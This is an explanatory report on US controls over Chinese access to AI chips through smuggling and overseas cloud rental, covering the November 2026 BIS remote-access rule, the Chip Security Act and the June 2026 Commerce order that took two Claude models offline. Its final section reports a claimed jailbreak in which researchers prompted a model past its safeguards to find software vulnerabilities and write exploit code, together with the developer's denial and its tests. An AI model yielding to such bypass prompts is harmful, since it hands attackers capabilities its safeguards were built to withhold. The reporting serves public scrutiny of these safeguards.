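The ranges overlap too much to say with confidence whether Chinese companies get more computing power from smuggling or from rental. A single new case can change the smuggling estimates considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro allegations became public. But the estimates indicate that even if customs officers had stopped every smuggled chip, Chinese companies would still have had hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents to rent.

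A rented chip is probably also more useful than a smuggled one. Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair them. Rental customers get working machines and technical support when they fail. But a rental can end, while a smuggled chip stays in China until it wears out.

Estimates of chip smuggling and chip rental are also uncertain for different reasons. Smugglers hide what they do, so better estimates depend on catching more of them. Rentals leave a complete commercial record because providers bill their customers. ChinaTalk argues that the US government could largely replace the guesswork about rentals by requiring cloud providers to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, and by finding out who uses the data centres of the smaller foreign operators.

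### What a chip's location can show

Members of Congress have responded to smuggling with proposals to check where exported chips are. The most demanding kind of check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key inside its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

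maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from one of Indosat's chips in 12 milliseconds. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 200 × 12 ÷ 2 = 1,200 kilometres away. It could be in Jakarta, which is about 900 kilometres from Singapore. It can't be in mainland China, because even the nearest part of Hainan, the southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, a signal could have travelled only 1,800 kilometres each way in that time.

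The method gives only a chip's maximum distance from the server. Indirect cables, busy networks and slow processing all lengthen the delay, which makes the chip look further away than it is. An honest owner can therefore fail the test. A reply that took 25 milliseconds would be consistent with a chip in Jakarta or in Hainan, and the inspector would need a server closer to Jakarta to rule out Hainan. It is much harder to make a chip look closer than it is, because nobody can make the signal arrive early. A smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server.

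Nvidia already has a less demanding tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor how their chips perform across data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it could also indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this but would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling. As described, the software gives this information to the customer, and a customer who has sold chips to a smuggler has no reason to pass it on.

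The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking. According to Newsroom America, the bill allows for facility inspections, company statements, or signals that a chip sends when it comes online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

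The bill's flexibility could make the checks weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among the methods, including "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can move things beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors come at short notice. The department would also have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

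By 8 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that Congress had moved in July to include it and two other chip measures in the annual defence bill, over Beijing's objections. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and Scott gave it on 3 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text House Republicans released on 8 December requires businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld expected a House vote as early as that week. A former White House official told them that a separate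 measure in the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.

The two measures have to be separate because location checks cannot detect rental. In the committee's version, the checks must help establish whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Tencent's chips were in Japan and Australia, and the chips that Alibaba and ByteDance rented were in Southeast Asian data centres whose operators could legally install them. Like INF Tech's, these chips would pass every check. The results would be the same if a hospital in Jakarta were using them, because a chip's reply does not identify its user.

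Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Location checks would help to find the other 50,000, if they exist somewhere else. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. Location checks would not detect this, because Megaspeed could sell access to chips that never left its own buildings.

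Location checks still have some value for controlling access. A cloud operator can cut off a customer only while it holds the machines, so a regulator who relies on the operator needs to know that the chips are still there. Foster wants to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This could control use more directly, but only if the licence depended on the customer as well as the owner.

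### Should the United States have left rental open?

Some analysts defended the gap as useful. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a complete ban would be premature because providers keep control over the chips they rent out. Tan sets out further arguments for this view and the replies to them.

The argument from visibility is that a Chinese developer is easier to watch on a rented machine than on its own chips in China. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. But most of the known rentals are not from American providers on American soil, which weakens the argument. Indosat is Indonesian, for example, and Datasection is Japanese. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer foreign sites because the US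 government can collect less there. The Johor cluster supports the argument better because its provider, Oracle, is American, but King is not aware of any American provider that tells the government how much it rents to Chinese customers. On the public record, the government could watch some rentals but had no routine system for doing so. Intelligence agencies may know more than they publish, so outsiders cannot rule out that the arrangement has been valuable.

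Revoking access depends on operators that have little reason to do it. Indosat bought $100 million of equipment because it had INF Tech as a customer, and Datasection gets nearly all its AI revenue through one intermediary. These companies would lose the most from ending the service. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have also signed contracts for five to seven years, according to Tan. That is a long time in AI, and it makes an early exit expensive. The US government has influence over the operators because they will want Nvidia's next chips. It could have attached conditions to exports from the start, but rarely did. Revoking access also stops only future work. If a company has already trained a model and copied the weights home, closing its account does not recover them.

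Nvidia's argument is about market share, and its spokesperson called winning the business of these foreign clouds "critical" to American technology leadership. GovAI warned that a ban would push customers towards less regulated providers and give China a stronger incentive to develop its own chips. Tan adds that operators might switch to Chinese hardware to avoid the cost of checking their customers, and that American technical standards could lose influence in the region as a result.

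In the short term, operators had few alternatives to American chips. Tan reports that Chinese suppliers faced a severe shortage of AI chips for export. ChinaTalk estimates that China's chipmakers had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents in total, compared with 20 million from the leading chip designers worldwide. The risk of operators switching is more serious over a longer period, because those that replace their machines every few years will have more alternatives each time. But rental can also hurt American companies. Nvidia sells the chips, while American model developers face Chinese competitors who trained on them. Rental may therefore help Nvidia's market share but hurt the developers', and the phrase "American technology leadership" covers both.

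The last argument is that the US government can carry out the threat of cloud restrictions only once. If it restricts rental early, it gains a little but has less to threaten China with when Chinese AI becomes more dangerous. China can also retaliate. In 2025, after the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned Chinese subsidiaries, China restricted exports of rare earths, partly in response to tariffs. Both governments then suspended their restrictions for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry needs.

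But open rental also weakens the US government's existing threat to withhold chips. The government has traded permission to buy chips for Chinese concessions, including access to rare earths, and that permission is worth less to a company that can rent better chips in Malaysia. Tan notes that China responded coolly when the Trump administration offered to allow sales of the H200, and lists remote access to the best chips as one reason Beijing feels less dependent on buying them. China's policy of promoting its own chips is another reason for the cool response. Tan also observes that the legal authority to restrict rental would give the government leverage even if it never used that authority. That is a good reason to acquire it and hold it in reserve.

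## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the rental of advanced chips through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has had a chance to comment. Congress had not yet settled whether BIS had the authority to do this. The central provision of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Renting out a chip is still not an export in itself, but the remote user's identity now helps determine whether somebody needs a licence to move or transfer the chip.

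According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Commerce was under pressure at the time over Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that Commerce was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that week after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of the company.

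### Earlier attempts to reach remote users

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify who their foreign customers were, using know-your-customer checks like those banks already carry out. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers, so it would have applied whether or not anything had been exported. It would have covered an American provider's computer in Virginia, but not one that Indosat or Datasection owned and rented out under its own name. The department had not finalized the proposal when the Biden administration left office a year later.

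The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 attempted much more. It sorted the world into three tiers, with a presumption that BIS would refuse licences for the third, which included China. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that the rule was also meant to restrict China's access to computing power in offshore data centres. An account on the legal news site JD Supra describes a licence exception for a group of allied countries, under which some buyers had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside the group, including by renting them out as infrastructure. For large shipments, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first chip left. The cut-off was 253 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, which is about 16,000 H100s.

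The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removes it, along with its control on model weights. Some of the Diffusion Rule's customer checks remained in individual licences. Morgan Lewis (2026) observes that the administration imposed many of the same requirements country by country or case by case, for example when it authorised chip sales to the Middle East.

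The January 2026 rule on the H200 wrote such conditions into published policy. It let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) consider licences for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and exchange data with their memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applicants had to screen remote users and certify that there was enough supply in the United States and that a third party there had tested the chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. These conditions applied only to sales to China, so they did not cover, for example, a Blackwell chip going to Indonesia.

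Chips going to Indonesia were subject to the headquarters test of November 2023. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance confirming that this test still applied despite the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. But the test covered only the company receiving the chips, so Indosat passed. Section 744.24 extends the test to the data centre's customers, a change BIS calls "a logical extension of existing controls".

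### How section 744.24 works

The requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, as the EAR already defined them, of advanced chips, computers containing them, and related software or technology. The section does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold by itself. Morrison Foerster points out that a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the requirement by building the chip into a server with few other American parts. The EAR normally exempt foreign products with a small enough share of US content, but that exemption is unavailable to anyone who knows of the prohibited use.

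The party making the shipment or transfer must have "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, of how the data centre will use the item. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. Aivres would have had little doubt about how the racks would be used, since it had reportedly lined up INF Tech before selling them.

For the requirement to apply, the seller must know that the data centre will provide computing power to a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The data centre itself can be anywhere. The new section is aimed at cases such as a data centre in Osaka or Jakarta with a customer from Shanghai. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on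 sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction as one on data centres in the embargoed countries, but a licence requirement for those already existed.

The rule covers computing power that reaches the customer directly or indirectly. Tencent got its chips through Datasection and then, it seems, through another Japanese company, so Datasection could not satisfy the rule by establishing that its own customer was Japanese.

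A licence is required only when the computing power is "significant", meaning more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. For example, an operator might run 500 H100s in Osaka and 500 in Sydney for the same Chinese customer. Each site is below the limit, but together they exceed it if they work as one system.

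BIS reviews licence applications case by case, with no general presumption of refusal. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media user sees next, because BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. Companies such as ByteDance therefore need no licence for a large, ordinary part of their business, but the exemption is awkward to enforce. It depends on what the customer is computing, which is harder for a provider to check than where the customer has its headquarters. ByteDance also trains language models, and could later train them on a cluster it rented for TikTok's video feed.

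### The threshold in chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chip handles several kinds of operation, the highest result counts. The usual figure leaves out sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. The fastest version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

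TPP of an H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Its 16-bit speed is half as high and gives the same answer. The January 2026 rule is consistent with this rating. It named the H200, which has essentially the same processor as the H100 and more memory, as an example of a chip below its limit of 21,000. Dividing the new threshold by the rating gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

which means that a customer with 757 H100s is just under the limit and the 758th puts it over. Fewer Blackwell chips are enough, because each is faster. Their rating depends on the version.

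| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillions per second) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Blackwell B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Blackwell in a 72-chip rack | 5,000 | 40,000 | 301 |

INF Tech's 32 racks held about 2,304 Blackwell chips, with a combined TPP of between 83 and 92 million, about seven times the threshold. Five racks would have been enough to cross it.

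A customer who used 758 H100s for a year to train one model, at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. A customer below the American threshold can therefore still train a substantial model, though the largest developers use far more computing power. The American threshold measures capacity rather than total operations, so a customer can do twice as much by renting for twice as long.

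This kind of threshold avoids Ord's objection to limits on training runs. Section 744.24 counts the chips whether they train a model or run one, unless they run a recommender system.

It is less clear whether an operator must add its customers' computing power together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in one of the listed places, whereas Morrison Foerster describes a total for "companies". For example, if an operator has 100 Chinese customers with eight H100s each, every customer is far below the limit, but together they have 800 chips. Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up capacity. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027.

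### What still triggers the licence

Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule materially narrows BIS's 2009 position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it. A company that sends a chip to an Indonesian data centre is making an ordinary export, and the rule attaches a condition about who will use the chip. End-use controls for missiles and chemical weapons have long worked this way.

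The difficult case is a chip that has already been exported. Suppose an operator in Tokyo buys 1,000 H100s for a Japanese hospital group, loses the contract, and rents them to a company in Shanghai instead. The chips stay in the same racks, but the EAR count a change in an item's end use as an in-country transfer, and under section 744.24 the new rental is such a change. The operator would need a licence before starting the service. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the current holder of the chips played no part in the original sale.

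BIS extends its control on chips to rentals by treating a new cloud customer as a change in the chip's end use, and therefore as a transfer. This reading fits the wording of the definition but is in tension with the 2009 letter, which said that the provider of a computing service was not transferring anything. If every new cloud customer were a change in end use, rentals of controlled computers would always have been transfers. So far, BIS has drawn this conclusion only for rentals that involve advanced chips, large amounts of computing power and customers from the listed places. Morrison Foerster also says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote users, so companies that relied on the old letters have reason to worry about past deals as well as future ones.

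#### Data centres in the United States

Section 744.24 does not stop a data centre in Virginia from renting to a Chinese company, because selling a chip to an American cloud company for use in the United States is neither an export nor an in-country transfer. The preamble refers to data centres "wherever located", but a licence is still required only for one of the three acts.

The gap may be partly deliberate, since Chinese companies that lose their foreign suppliers could move to American ones, where they are easier to watch. But the rule does not require US data centres to report these customers, so watching them would depend on intelligence collection or voluntary cooperation. The gap also leaves these companies with the computing power the rule was supposed to deny them.

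#### Services that already exist

A separate provision covers data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This provision may matter more in the short term than the control on new shipments because many of the existing contracts are long.

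The threat is stronger for some operators than for others. Datasection has announced plans to buy many more chips and would lose a great deal if it could not. An operator that set up a single data centre for one customer might prefer to keep collecting rent and never buy American hardware again. BIS could put such a company on the Entity List, but the chips it already had would keep working.

#### Rentals split among providers

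A Chinese developer could also get 7,000 H100s by renting 700 from each of ten unrelated providers. Each rental would be below the limit, and the data centres would not be linked in any obvious way, so based on the available descriptions, none of the ten providers would need a licence.

Splitting the chips up makes them less useful for training one large model, which needs fast connections between them. It hinders inference much less, since different users can be served from different data centres. A developer can also run many small experiments this way. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing large training runs than to keeping Chinese companies from running their models on American chips, although BIS gives both as reasons for it.

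Nobody can add up the ten rentals, because each provider sees only its own share and the licensing system keeps no record of deals below the threshold. Reports to a central agency, like those proposed in 2024, could fill this gap. They would have to cover small customers as well as large ones, which would make them more intrusive and more expensive.

### Applying the rule to the known rentals

The new rule has a second licence requirement that applies regardless of who the remote user is. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly reports.

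If the companies made the same deals after 19 November 2026, the two requirements would apply as follows.

| Deal | Licence because of the country? | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Indosat buys Blackwells in Indonesia and rents them to INF Tech | Yes | Yes, at about seven times the threshold |
| Datasection buys Blackwells in Japan and Australia for Tencent's use through an intermediary | No | Yes, if the supplier knows who the user is |
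| Oracle installs chips in Malaysia for ByteDance | No, if the reports are filed | Yes, above the threshold, unless they run recommender systems |
| A cloud company in Virginia rents chips to a Chinese developer | No | No |

The country requirement is easier to enforce, because a licensing officer can see the destination on the application. The rule's effect on the Datasection deal depends on what the supplier knows about a customer two companies away. Nvidia would have to extend its existing checks on its cloud partners to the partners' customers, and perhaps to those customers' customers.

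The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have chips they design made abroad. It leaves chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip ordered by a designer in one of the affected countries is not an advanced data-centre chip. Without this change, a company that lost its rented Nvidia chips would have had a stronger reason to design its own and have them made abroad.

### The Remote Access Security Act

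Congress has been considering a bill to control the rental itself. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and the House has passed it. Lawler argued that physical export controls do not apply to access through the cloud, which gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them, according to ABC News. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR, to extend the government's export-control powers to remote access.

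With that authority, BIS could require a licence without first identifying an export or a change in end use. It could require one from the data centre in Virginia, or from an operator whose chips arrived years ago and whose customer has never changed. It would also have a stronger position in a dispute about whether a new rental counts as an in-country transfer.

The reach of such a law depends first on which items it covers. A law that gave BIS power over remote access to everything on the Commerce Control List would extend well beyond AI chips. For example, it could let BIS reconsider its 2014 opinion on foreign governments that use encryption software through cloud storefronts. A law limited to advanced chips would not affect that opinion.

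Which users the law covers matters just as much. If it covered foreign persons in general, BIS would have the power to regulate a German company's use of an American cloud. A headquarters test like the one in section 744.24 is narrower and easier for providers to apply. But it would miss a Chinese government agent who rented machines as a private individual, and a company that had actually moved its head office from Shanghai to Singapore.

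The last choice is the type of cloud service, which, as IAPS pointed out, determines how far the bill covers managed platforms and AI models. Section 744.24 leaves a version of this problem unresolved. It applies when a data centre supplies computing power "to or for" a company, directly or indirectly. A Chinese company that bought enough answers from a model hosted in Japan could use the computing power of more than 758 H100s without renting any of them. The broad wording might cover this, though the company would have no control over the chips and could not use them to train its own model.

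#### The defence bill in December 2026

The annual defence bill offers a quicker path to a law. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Senator Tim Scott first endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

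If the former White House official described the bill's remote-access measure correctly, it would oblige the Commerce Department to require licences, not merely allow it to. A president would also find the measure harder to trade away in negotiations with China than a rule that BIS can amend by itself. The bill still needed the votes of both chambers and the president's signature.

### Objections to the rule

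The first doubt is whether BIS can enforce the rule. The largest data centres are difficult to hide, but 758 H100s draw only about one megawatt before cooling, which would not stand out in an industrial district. A data centre also looks the same from outside whoever its customers are. The Megaspeed case suggests how slow an investigation can be. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement, reported by ABC News, that Commerce began investigating the company in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and carried out on-site checks with the Singapore police the following month. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

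Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) makes a related objection, that BIS has not shown how much more diversion extra licences would prevent than better enforcement of the existing rules. This is a fair point about smuggling, but it does not apply to rental, where there was no rule to enforce. BIS may also have less work than the number of data centres suggests, because most of the estimated rentals are probably at a few very large sites and companies have to do the first round of checks themselves. If BIS found and stopped only the ten or twenty largest rentals, it would still remove much of the computing power it is worried about.

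Shell companies are a harder problem. The rule applies to an ordinary subsidiary based on its ultimate parent, and the words "direct or indirect" cover intermediaries. But a developer could have a friendly businessperson in a third country own the company that signs the contract. This would probably be illegal, since computing power supplied "for" the developer should still count, but the provider might have no way of knowing about it, and it needs a licence only if it knows. Ownership records can be false or out of date. Technical evidence, such as the network addresses from which engineers log in, may reveal more, but only if someone is required to check it.

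Before November 2026, INF Tech could legally bypass the export controls by renting its chips openly, under a contract its lawyers could approve. A company that wants the same chips now may have to break the rule by using a shell company to deceive its supplier. Both the company and the supplier can face penalties if investigators find out. Large companies with business in the United States have more to lose from this than a small front company does.

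Host countries have a different complaint. Bureaucracy Times notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for singling out the five destinations, and that being a centre for electronics or data storage does not show that a country tolerates smuggling. The exemption for American companies also puts local ones at a disadvantage. A Malaysian cloud company must now apply for a licence and wait, while an American competitor building in Malaysia can import the same chips and file reports. BIS would probably reply that it can hold American companies to their obligations more easily, which explains the exemption but will not satisfy a government that wanted its own cloud industry.

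EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that two Singaporean ministries were consulting companies about how the rule would affect their business. The ministries also said that they "do not condone" the use of ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. According to the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

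China objected within a day. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" refers to the rule's control over contracts between, say, a Japanese company and a Chinese one, on the ground that the chips derive from American technology. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. China's earlier restrictions on rare earths show that it has effective options.

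Supporters reply that the United States was already losing its advantage under the earlier policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such gaps for years. The administration seems less sure how much conflict with China it wants. BIS issued the rule on the day President Trump left for a trip to Asia, where he was expected to meet Xi Jinping. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the Megaspeed restrictions to avoid damaging relations with China, and said he understood both sides of the argument. Because BIS will decide licences case by case, the administration can make the rule much stricter or looser in practice without changing its text.

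## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

BIS restricts the remote use of chips by attaching conditions to the licence for shipping them. That method does not work for a model that its developer runs on US servers, because the developer ships nothing to its users abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, restricted two such models anyway by treating foreigners' use of them as a kind of export.

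### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic considered it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

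Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Within hours it had switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

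A second letter, on 26 June, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first.

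Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as citing BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. With this wording, Lutnick did not concede that the order had been a mistake or that Commerce had lacked the power to issue it.

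### The reported jailbreak

The letter gave a general reason, which was that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no specific details, as Anthropic complained on the evening it arrived in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

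Officials gave reporters more detail. One told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had found prompts that bypassed the safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

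In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) summarises a similar account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had jailbroken Fable, and Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The two accounts name different models, but Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so someone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

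Anthropic denied that anyone had done this. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

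These tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced more on a harder target. Commerce kept its own assessment private, so outsiders could not compare it with these tests.

Commerce's position is also hard to reconcile with what happened before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Anthropic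 says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Commerce may have thought that even a rare bypass was unacceptable in a model this capable. But other developers' models had similar weaknesses, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict them in the same way. Anthropic was already suing the government because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Some observers therefore suspected that Commerce was singling the company out, as the lawyer Brian Egan noted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

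### Why American customers lost access too

Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could have blocked foreign network addresses, but the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, whose addresses look like everyone else's.

Checking identity documents would have been of limited help. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* points out that driver's licences in most states do not show citizenship. A passport does, but many Americans have none, and the order also allowed access for permanent residents, who hold foreign passports.

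PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that Anthropic announced identity checks on 8 June, to take effect on 8 July. The announcement came four days before the order, although *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, presumes that Anthropic changed its policy to comply with the order. The new policy would not have solved the problem, because it applied only to consumer accounts. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) excludes business plans and the platform through which software developers use Claude.

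Business accounts are harder to check. If a hospital in Ohio uses scheduling software that sends requests to Claude, Anthropic can identify the software company that pays for the requests, but not the nurse who typed one. Some requests come from automated programs rather than people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies may have to control access inside every internal tool and autonomous agent that passes data to a restricted model. To comply without a general shutdown, Anthropic would have needed each business customer to check its staff and its own customers, which nobody could do in 90 minutes.

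The order was also unclear about what it controlled. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities, which would have had very different effects.

| What the order might control | Foreign nationals affected | What Anthropic would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Employees who can open the file | Restrict access to the file |
| Dangerous answers | Users who ask for them | Filter those answers |
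| Any use of the model | All users and employees | Check everyone's nationality, or shut down |

A control on the weights would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. But Rozenshtein notes that it could have kept some of the company's researchers from accessing the model just when they were needed to fix it.

The letter required a licence for each "Model", and Anthropic took this to cover any use. The law firm Mayer Brown reads it the same way in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The broadest reading was also the safest, because a violation could bring criminal penalties and there was no time to ask for clarification.

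The exemption of 26 June avoided the nationality problem by approving organisations. Foreign employees of a listed organisation could also use Mythos 5, so nobody had to check passports.

### The argument that answering a prompt is an export

Commerce has not published a full legal argument, but its letter relies on something like the following:

1. The model is an item that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover, either as technology or as software.
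2. Anthropic transmits or releases the model to anyone it allows to prompt it.
3. Transmitting or releasing the model to someone abroad is an export, and releasing it to a foreign national in the United States is a deemed export.
4. These exports need a licence, because the letter of 12 June says so.

If all four premises are true, Anthropic needs a licence before it can answer a foreign national's prompt. The third premise mostly restates existing law, though the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code.

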